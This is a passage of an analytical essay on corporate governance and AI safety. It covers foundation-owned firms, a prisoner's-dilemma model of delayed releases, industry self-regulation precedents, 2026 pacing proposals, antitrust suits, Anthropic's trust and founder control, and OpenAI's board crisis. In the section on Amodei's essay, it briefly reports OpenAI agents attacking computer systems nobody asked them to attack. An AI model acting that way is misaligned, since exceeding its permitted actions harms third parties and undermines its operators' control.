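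The Chouinards gave up their claim to Patagonia's profits but kept much of their influence. They continue to "guide" the company, the trust and the nonprofit (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*). The gift made it harder for a later owner to drop practices that the family had already chosen to pay for, but it didn't require Patagonia to earn less than before.

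### How long foundation-owned companies last

Earlier studies, mainly of Danish and German firms, found that foundation-owned companies did on average about as well as other companies or slightly better. Many economists had expected them to be badly run, since nobody on the foundation's board gets richer by watching the managers closely.

Scholars disagree about why companies such as Novo Nordisk succeed. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, argue that a sense of purpose can replace shareholder control. Eldar and Ørberg think these companies succeed because they pursue profit much as their competitors do.

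The best evidence on survival comes from Denmark. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012. It estimated that a foundation-owned company had a 30 percent chance of lasting more than 40 years, compared with 10 percent for other companies.

That gap is partly misleading, because founders usually hand over a company that has already succeeded, often some 30 years after starting it, so companies that fail young never become foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also looked at companies that had reached the age of 30. Of these, 80 percent of the ordinary companies had disappeared by the age of 60, compared with 30 percent of the foundation-owned ones. But they counted many mergers as disappearances, so a company sold for a fortune could look like a failure.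 When they compared foundation-owned companies with family firms, the difference in yearly closures and mergers was too small to be reliable.

Foundation-owned companies also borrowed less, with equity funding 52 percent of their assets, compared with 42 percent at other companies. They changed managers less often, although they reacted more sharply than most after a loss. They scored only about 0.01 higher than similar companies on an index of long-term behaviour that runs from 0 to 1.

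Thomsen and colleagues warn that founders may choose a foundation because their company is already patient, in which case the foundation didn't cause the patience. They didn't test whether patience improved financial results or measure whether these companies gave up profit for the public's sake, and a company can last for a century without doing so.

For AI, a foundation's dislike of risk may matter more than its long life. A foundation with most of its wealth in one company has good reason to avoid an accident that would bankrupt the company. But like any other shareholder, it can lose no more than the value of its stake, so this gives it no reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

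### When owners give a company away

A company is easiest to give away when one person or family owns it, as the Chouinards owned Patagonia, because nobody else has to consent. Anthropic's seven founders together own only about 14 percent of their company, and buying out everyone else at a valuation of $1 trillion would cost about $860 billion. They could copy Novo Nordisk more easily than Patagonia, since they can already outvote the other shareholders on most matters. If they could pass those votes to a foundation along with their shares, the foundation could control the company while other investors kept most of the profits.

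The need for money is a harder obstacle. Thomsen and colleagues think foundation ownership suits companies that can fund much of their growth from earnings, because selling new shares weakens the foundation's control. Patagonia could grow this way. Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors in February 2026, ten times what Patagonia was worth. Its computing commitments, spread evenly over ten years, would cost about $75 billion a year, more than its annualized revenue of $67 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

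A frontier AI company might outgrow this problem. If it earned $100 billion a year after paying for its computers, it could do without new investors, and its founders could give their shares away without leaving it short of cash. But by then the gift would cost them far more, and the company might already have made its most dangerous decisions.

Personal wealth is not an obstacle. Hershey and Chouinard were rich before they gave their companies away, and so are Anthropic's founders.

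Taxes can encourage such gifts or prevent them. High taxes on private wealth helped foundation ownership spread in the Nordic countries. In the United States, a private foundation that keeps more than 20 percent of a company can face a tax of up to 200 percent on the excess. The rules date from a 1969 law, which made the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation reduce its stake in Johnson & Johnson. The Hershey trust avoided the tax through an exemption that Congress seems to have written partly for it. AI founders who wanted a foundation to control their company would probably need a structure like Patagonia's, in which a trust holds the votes.

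Founders also give their companies to foundations when they have no child able and willing to take over. Hershey is the clearest case. This reason matters less at a large AI company, because its founders can retire by hiring a successor and selling their shares on the stock market, without deciding who should own the company.

### Foundations that need the money

Hershey and Novo Nordisk have both had outside shareholders for decades under a controlling trust or foundation. The Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue that this record doesn't show it is safe to buy shares in an AI company with a similar owner, because the Hershey trust and the Novo Nordisk Foundation want much the same thing as other shareholders.

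Hershey's trustees have to provide money for the school, and Fried and Reiter argue that the trustees would break this duty by appointing directors who put other goals ahead of profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has to give the company a stable basis and support research, hospital work and other good causes, and most of this requires steady dividends. The OpenAI Foundation's purpose, by contrast, is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, which may require OpenAI to turn down profitable work.

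The events of 2002 weaken Fried and Reiter's argument a little, since Hershey's shareholders missed out on $2.7 billion even though the trustees had good reason to want the money. But that conflict came from outside the trust, and I think Fried and Reiter are right about the main point. Patagonia's trust can put the environment ahead of profit without upsetting investors because the company has no investors. Hershey and Novo Nordisk do have them, but their controlling owners depend on the same profits as the other shareholders. None of the three companies had to keep raising money from people whose returns it might sacrifice.

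The same reasoning applies to charities that expect to receive AI shares. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which comes to about $112 billion at the offer price. The mildest 90-day delay would cost the causes they support about $2.6 billion. A charity counting on this money to treat malaria could have good reason to oppose the delay.

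## Can one firm hold back if its rivals do not?

A foundation can protect a cautious company from impatient investors, but not from competitors. If Anthropic held back a dangerous model and another company released a similar one, Anthropic's owners would lose money and the public would be no safer. This replacement argument is the most serious objection to asking shareholders for a sacrifice, because it applies even to owners who would give up money for safety.

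### A game between two companies

Suppose two AI companies, each worth $1 trillion, are about to release equally powerful models. Each can release now or spend 90 days on more tests. As in the earlier example, each loses $23 billion if both wait. If only one waits, it loses $72 billion and its rival gains $49 billion.

Suppose also that criminals might use an untested model to cause a disaster so bad that governments would close both companies. If both companies wait, the chance of such a disaster falls by 5 percentage points, which is worth $50 billion to each company's owners. If only one waits, the chance stays the same, because the criminals need only one model. The table compares each outcome with what happens if both release now.

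| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gains $27 billion; B gains $27 billion | A loses $72 billion; B gains $49 billion |
| **A releases now** | A gains $49 billion; B loses $72 billion | No change for either |

Whatever B does, A's owners are better off if A releases. They gain $49 billion instead of $27 billion if B waits, and they avoid a $72 billion loss if B releases. B's owners reason the same way, so both companies release and each misses the $27 billion gain it would have had if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

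Altruism does not solve the problem. Suppose waiting together would also spare the public $500 billion of expected harm. An owner of A who cared about strangers as much as herself still wouldn't want A to wait alone, because that would prevent none of the harm.

But this holds only if the replacement is almost complete. If the rival's model were a little weaker, waiting alone might prevent 5 percent of the public harm, or $25 billion. That is more than the $23 billion that the two companies' owners would lose between them, so under the voting rule of Broccardo and colleagues, a small shareholder with a little altruism should vote to wait. The argument against waiting alone can also be stronger than the table suggests, because holding back makes the public less safe if the customers go to a more reckless company.

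A binding agreement would leave the two companies with a choice between gaining $27 billion each and gaining nothing. If waiting together cut the chance of ruin by more than 7.2 percentage points, a company whose rival was waiting would lose more by going ahead than the $72 billion it stood to gain. Each company might then need only proof that the other was waiting, without penalties. If waiting cut the risk by less, they would need inspections and penalties.

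A third company could spoil the agreement. If it stayed out and took 5 percent of later profits from each of the other two, both would again lose $72 billion, and the criminals would have their model.

### DuPont waits for a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. It then spent years opposing regulation and cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely.

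DuPont began to support international limits on CFCs in 1986, after scientists found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, under which rich countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, still told three senators that the evidence didn't justify stopping production. Later that month a scientific panel reported ozone losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

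DuPont sacrificed little by giving up CFCs and may even have expected to gain. CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, or 2 percent of its sales, and the company was well placed to sell the substitutes, which cost customers several times as much.

If DuPont had quit in 1980, its customers could have bought the same chemicals from its competitors. By 1988 the treaty limited those competitors too, and it restricted trade in CFCs with countries that refused to join. So when DuPont announced that it would quit, governments had already made it much harder for competitors to replace its sales. The announcement may still have helped governments go further, since the biggest producer no longer defended the product. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

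An AI company would have a similar reason to welcome a ban on a dangerous kind of model if it had a safer kind that its rivals couldn't match, but not if it had only the dangerous kind.

### A safety club without penalties

The American chemical industry tried to improve its conduct without a treaty or a law. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public came to distrust chemical companies in general. In 1988 the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, which required members to adopt codes on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. In the programme's first decade, the association did not require outside inspections and expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

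The management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They took the toxic releases that American factories must report to the government, weighted them by each chemical's toxicity, and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers at the start, and they then improved more slowly than non-members.

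King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. A company could join, share the good reputation and leave the expensive work to others. Members' slow improvement might instead mean they had harder problems to fix. But in a 2013 study, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to account for differences between companies and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to comparable plants.

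### Why nuclear operators obeyed their inspectors

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 frightened every American nuclear operator, because another accident at any plant could have ended the industry. Later that year, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other operators, inspect and grade each plant roughly every two years. INPO's president presented the grades privately to the assembled chief executives, so those with the worst plants had to face their peers.

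In *Hostages of Each Other*, his 1994 book on INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees found that peer pressure worked partly because a government regulator backed it up. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had complained about poor management for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's directors a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left.

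Operators also had financial reasons to listen to INPO. All of them were members, and their shared insurer considered INPO's grades when setting premiums. Federal law made all operators contribute if the damage from an accident at any plant exceeded its owner's insurance, up to $63 million per reactor from 1988. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s, partly because of stricter government rules.

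Most of INPO's members were electricity monopolies in their own regions, a big advantage that AI companies lack. A careful operator didn't lose customers to a careless one, and it could usually recover its costs through higher bills. Operators could show each other their weaknesses because they were not rivals. INPO therefore shows that companies can police each other when they share the danger and don't compete, which is a much easier problem than the one in the table.

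### AI companies offer to slow down together

AI companies have begun to describe their position in much the same terms as the two-company game. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, because AI might soon design its own successors. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by one company would accomplish much less, because it would mainly change who was in front.

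Anthropic also said an agreement would need well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. The companies would also have to check on each other, although a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* called such an agreement an extremely complex form of arms control.

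Anthropic made the offer days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. According to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. Anthropic gives up nothing unless everyone else accepts, so the offer gives investors little evidence of how much it would give up.

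Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because AI was helping to build AI. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted every frontier company to act as if this had happened to it, much as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island.

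Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian countries. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that companies acting together could gain this time without sacrificing commercial advantage. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which need not delay any model.

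Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Technology shares fell on the next trading day (CBS News, *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*). President Trump complained that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

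The agreement among the chief executives was less impressive than it looked, because each company in the game would like its rival to wait, and the surest way to encourage that is to say that everyone should. The political scientist Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A limit that kept every company in its current place would suit the leader best. Karpf doubted that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

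Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, gave investors little reason to expect the company to hold back alone. Mowshowitz read it as a promise to let the evaluators in, with everything else depending on the rest of the industry. Anthropic had made a similar admission in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reported how it divides its computing power and how much of its research AI performs. The company said it would expect these figures to change if companies coordinated.

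In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei gave no argument for his claim that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

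Amodei also answered the replacement argument with what he calls the race to the top. When engineers chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asked them to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. He reported that after a few of these conversations the other companies became much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company that adopts a costly safety practice alone can sometimes get its rivals to adopt it too.

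This should work best for cheap practices that engineers or customers value, such as publishing safety research. It should work less well for a long delay, because a rival that copied the delay would give up the customers it had just won. Amodei also thinks that the leading company has the most influence on others, which gives a cautious company a reason to stay ahead and so to speed up the race. He proposed legislation as well, which would bind even companies that don't care what engineers think of them. His proposals include speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human control.

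### Measuring a slowdown

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people (OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*). Companies would agree on the limits and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before each increase in capability (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

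OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A lower loss means a better model. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, which companies rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. But he warned that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it doesn't measure the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies could also game the measure, and a limit on loss would push them to put more effort into the second stage. A company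 could then keep its promise without slowing down, much as chemical companies could adopt Responsible Care's codes and go on polluting.

Another option is to limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to write a definition of capabilities research that companies could not evade by relabelling their projects. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research escape the limit.

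Any such limit also needs inspectors, and competition makes inspection harder. The evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. But a rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic would have to take METR's word for much of the evidence, whereas nuclear operators could look at each other's grades.

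### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

American antitrust law usually forbids competitors to agree to compete less. On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in California for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. They asked for triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the consumers relied on executives' public statements, not leaked documents. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and a colleague of his confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint treats Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and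 Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway. It doesn't allege that their safety concerns are fake.

Antitrust officials have good reason to be suspicious of a joint delay, because it could be a profitable cartel rather than a sacrifice. Suppose that, in the two-company game, waiting together also saved each company $30 billion on computing and staff. Each company's owners would then be $7 billion better off even if the delay did nothing for safety, and customers would be stuck with older models.

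AI companies asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies were sincere in asking for regulation and exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. The request had some support in Congress, where senators tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

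Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. A company can already ask the Justice Department to review a plan before carrying it out. One contributor warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. Another doubted that agencies could weigh safety against lost competition, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court case. In that case, the court rejected professional engineers' defence that they had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

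The lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Sharing test methods or accident reports is much easier to defend than agreeing on a release date, but the replacement problem is worst for release dates. A law that set the pace for everyone would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than coordinating with each other.

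### Would a shutdown move governments?

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction reject the replacement argument. They want a frontier company to close and announce that it doesn't know how to make its product safe. A company that gave up hundreds of billions of dollars would be harder to dismiss than one that issued warnings while it kept building AI. The closure might persuade governments to act, and it would test rivals' claims that they would slow down if others did.

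The closure could be worthwhile even if it made a strict law only slightly more likely. By the earlier calculation, lowering every American's risk of death by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion to them in total. If a strict law would achieve that, closing a $1 trillion company would pay for itself if it made the law just 3 percentage points more likely. The $1 trillion figure overstates the cost to society, since rivals would pick up many of the customers.

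Selfish shareholders would still refuse to close the company. A 3 percent chance of that reduction in risk is worth about $3,000 to each person, so anyone with more than $3,000 in the company would lose by closing it. The proposal therefore depends on altruistic owners, or on managers whom the owners can't stop.

Sceptics doubt that people would understand the message of a closure. Many would assume that the company was failing and wanted a noble excuse, or that its managers were acting irrationally. A competitor could advertise the closure as proof of how powerful AI had become, claim to have a safer method and raise more money. The government might take the company's models and computers for military use, and other companies would hire its engineers. The world would also lose whatever safety research the company was doing. No large company seems to have closed voluntarily for a comparable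 reason, and tobacco companies kept selling cigarettes after it was widely known that smoking kills.

Supporters have answers to some of these objections. The company could spend its remaining money on safety research, much of which doesn't need the newest models. It could also stop training more powerful models but keep selling the ones it has, which would cost its owners less and help it keep its staff. But because this would cost owners less, it would also send a weaker signal, and customers would gradually leave as the old models fell behind.

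The leading company could send the clearest signal by holding back, because nobody could easily accuse it of doing so because it was losing. It would also give up the most money, and its owners would have to decide without knowing whether any government would respond. DuPont also led its industry, and it stopped making CFCs only after governments had signed a treaty and it had something else to sell.

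## Who can overrule shareholders at AI companies?

Most frontier AI companies can give up money without their shareholders' consent because somebody else controls them. Founders dominate several, while a trust has large powers at Anthropic and a foundation has them at OpenAI. Whether those in control would hold back a dangerous model depends on what they want, and on whether investors, suppliers and employees could stop them.

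### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. It has room for five trustees, none of whom should have a financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals, and choose new trustees by majority vote (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The physicist Chris Stubbs joined in October 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

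Shareholders elect the other three directors, but the founders have the deciding vote. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters and no claim on profits. Anthropic can sell any number of new shares without weakening this majority. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

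The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve this arrangement before the share sale. Later buyers could read about it in the prospectus. In that sense, Anthropic's shareholders have agreed that they may be unable to vote down a future sacrifice. But nobody told them how large a sacrifice to expect, and the early investors had a selfish reason to agree, because their shares were about to become much easier to sell.

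Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of Anthropic, but their shares carry no general vote. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering, and those shares carry no general vote either. Some of these companies have power through their contracts instead. Zinner lists rights over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. There is no sign that a supplier has used these rights to pressure Anthropic. The rights would matter most if a long delay left the company short of cash.

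### Who can end the trust

The trust's designers included a "failsafe" under which, according to Morley and colleagues, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that nobody could judge this failsafe without knowing how large the majority had to be. Amazon and Google might have reached that majority easily if they held enough of the shares that counted towards it.

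The share sale seems to have moved this power towards insiders. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees now have a special class of shares that can vote on only a few matters. Outside investors can't win any vote that counts the founders' 50.1 percent without the founders' support. The trust is therefore safer from impatient investors than before, but not from the founders, whom it might one day have to restrain.

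Mowshowitz says the trust will run the company once enough of the founders have left, but he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The directors it has chosen fit that description, and include Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the trust's fourth seat was empty in early October 2026. At that time, the trust's directors made up only half of the board, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie.

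Trustees may also neglect their job, and few people can sue them for it. According to Sharma, outside shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep that stake until the case ends. Since Amazon's and Google's shares don't count, 10 percent of the rest would be worth up to about $70 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion. Investors who bought in the November share sale can't qualify before November 2027. By comparison, shareholders need only $2 million worth of shares to sue the directors over how they balance profit against Anthropic's public purpose.

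The company, the trustees and the founders can enforce the agreement without meeting the 10 percent test. The founders would therefore be the people best placed to complain if the trustees were lenient with them.

### Who decides on a release?

Trustees don't approve individual models. As Popular AI points out, the filing says they have no authority over daily management or strategy. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether the resulting plan to develop or release a model can go ahead. A board committee helps oversee safety.

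The policy makes an exception relevant to the replacement argument. Sharma reports that both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests heavily on the claim that its model adds little to the risk already posed by other companies' models. This gives the trustees a say when the company is most tempted to justify going ahead by pointing to its rivals.

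In other cases the trust has to act through the directors it elects. If the chief executive insisted on releasing a model that the directors thought was too dangerous, they could overrule him or, as a last resort, replace him. OpenAI's board tried to replace its chief executive in 2023, and the attempt failed within five days.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its directors soon realised that donations would not pay for their plans, and in 2019 they moved the business into a subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's directors kept full control of the subsidiary and continued to choose their own successors. OpenAI capped the profits that investors and employees could receive, and warned investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation".

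In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held about 27 percent. Regardless of the size of its stake, the Foundation appoints every director and can veto major transactions, and its safety committee can block any company action that concerns safety or security, as Fried and Reiter explain. On those subjects the company's directors must ignore the investors' interests.

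On paper, OpenAI's investors have less power than Anthropic's, and its Foundation can stop a release more directly than Anthropic's trust can. But the Foundation put all but one of its own directors on the company's board, so most of the people who are supposed to restrain the company also oversee its business. The Foundation also has money at stake, since a policy that lowered OpenAI's value by $23 billion would have cost it about $6 billion at its original ownership share.

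The arrangement may not last, because OpenAI agreed on it with the attorneys general of California and Delaware and could ask them to change it. Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI did so after finding that its structure kept it from selling shares at a reasonable price. If he is right, prospective investors could weaken the Foundation by refusing to pay enough for OpenAI's shares.

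### Founders with most of the votes

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no trust or foundation with such powers. Their founders control them through shares with extra votes. Lichtenberg (2026) compares this arrangement with Anthropic's in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Company | Who can overrule the other shareholders | Source of the power |
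|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders, and a trust | 50.1 percent of general votes; the trust elects four of seven directors |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Appoints all directors; can block actions on safety grounds |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Just over half of the votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61 percent of the votes |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | A majority of the votes |

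Anthropic's founders own less of their company than the others do. Amodei's stake of about 2 percent is one of the smallest for a founder and chief executive taking a company public in recent decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. If Anthropic gave up profit for safety, each founder would therefore bear only a small part of the loss. In its filing, Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Other shareholders can do very little if that judgement turns out to be wrong.

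### Too little or too much

Fried and Reiter study "mission guardians", people who can put a company's mission ahead of its investors' returns although no investor chose them. By their count, only OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's have combined guardians, outside investors and a mission sharply at odds with profit.

Critics usually expect guardians to do too little. A company can reward a manager for raising profits, but it has no comparable way to measure and reward service to humanity. Guardians gain nothing by being strict, and founders, investors and staff all pressure them to give in.

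Fried and Reiter accept this but argue that guardians can also do too much. Since guardians answer to nobody, they may cost investors a lot of money and still set back their own mission. Fried and Reiter think this happened at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. The paper discloses that Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes.

### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

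Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made progressive causes part of the business. By 1999 the company's share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it the next year for $326 million. To win the deal, Unilever agreed to an eleven-seat board with nine independent directors who chose their own successors. Unilever filled the other two seats.

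Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran the finances and operations. The independent directors were responsible for the social mission, the integrity of the brand and the company's charitable giving. For two decades the two sides kept their disagreements private. The directors say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont.

The arrangement broke down in July 2021. The directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. The directors opposed sales in territories that Israel has controlled since 1967, but Israeli law didn't allow Zinger to refuse customers there while serving the rest of the country. The chief executive, whom Unilever had chosen, added a promise that the brand would stay in Israel on different terms, and the directors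 publicly disowned that promise.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued, and so did some of Unilever's investors. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, who had urged Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott, joined Unilever's board in July 2022. Two months later Jope announced that he would retire.

Unilever had settled with Zinger that June by giving him the permanent right to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had wanted him to stop selling in the disputed territories, but he no longer needed their licence. The directors sued Unilever twice. In the first settlement, Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights groups, and it later promised $2 million a year to support Palestinian almond farmers.

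In December 2025 Unilever finished separating its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum. Magnum limited the independent directors to nine years in office, which removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The former directors have challenged the changes in court.

Fried and Reiter put the damage to Unilever in the billions. Its shares lost almost $10 billion in value within days of the announcement, about 30 times what Unilever had paid for Ben & Jerry's. But in the same week Unilever published disappointing results and warned that rising commodity prices would reduce its margins, so the boycott may explain only a small part of the fall. New York's pension fund sold $111 million of shares in a company worth about $150 billion, too little to move the price much. Jope's departure also followed a failed attempt to buy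 a large business from the drug company GSK.

The evidence that the directors failed at their own mission is stronger. They tried to end the sales and instead made them permanent, although they won money for the almond farmers and Zinger lost the use of the English brand name.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's guardians had much more power than those at Ben & Jerry's, because they controlled the whole business. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: chief executive Sam Altman, chairman Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were former Facebook executive Adam D'Angelo and the researchers Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

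On Friday, November 17, the board dismissed Altman, saying publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. According to press reports, they worried that he was commercialising AI too quickly and telling them too little. They had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a research paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Personal tensions may have contributed.

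Microsoft owned 49 percent of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion to it, but learned of Sam Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did. Neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a vote. OpenAI's employees had been preparing to sell some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and investors and employees stood to lose most of that value if the staff left. When an OpenAI executive told the directors that letting the company die could not be their duty, one replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

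On Sunday the board appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman, signed it too and said he regretted his part.

The board gave in the next day. Altman got his job back, and of the directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. Sutskever later left and started a competing company, as did Mira Murati, whom the board had first named to replace Altman. Fried and Reiter think the affair may have made OpenAI less safe, because some of the people who cared most about safety went elsewhere.

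Microsoft had less to lose than OpenAI's other investors. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, its stake in OpenAI might have become nearly worthless, but it would have gained most of the people who made the stake valuable. The other investors could only hope that Altman returned. Microsoft, which was also a supplier to OpenAI, could influence the company without a board seat because it could hire the entire staff.

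### Employees as owners

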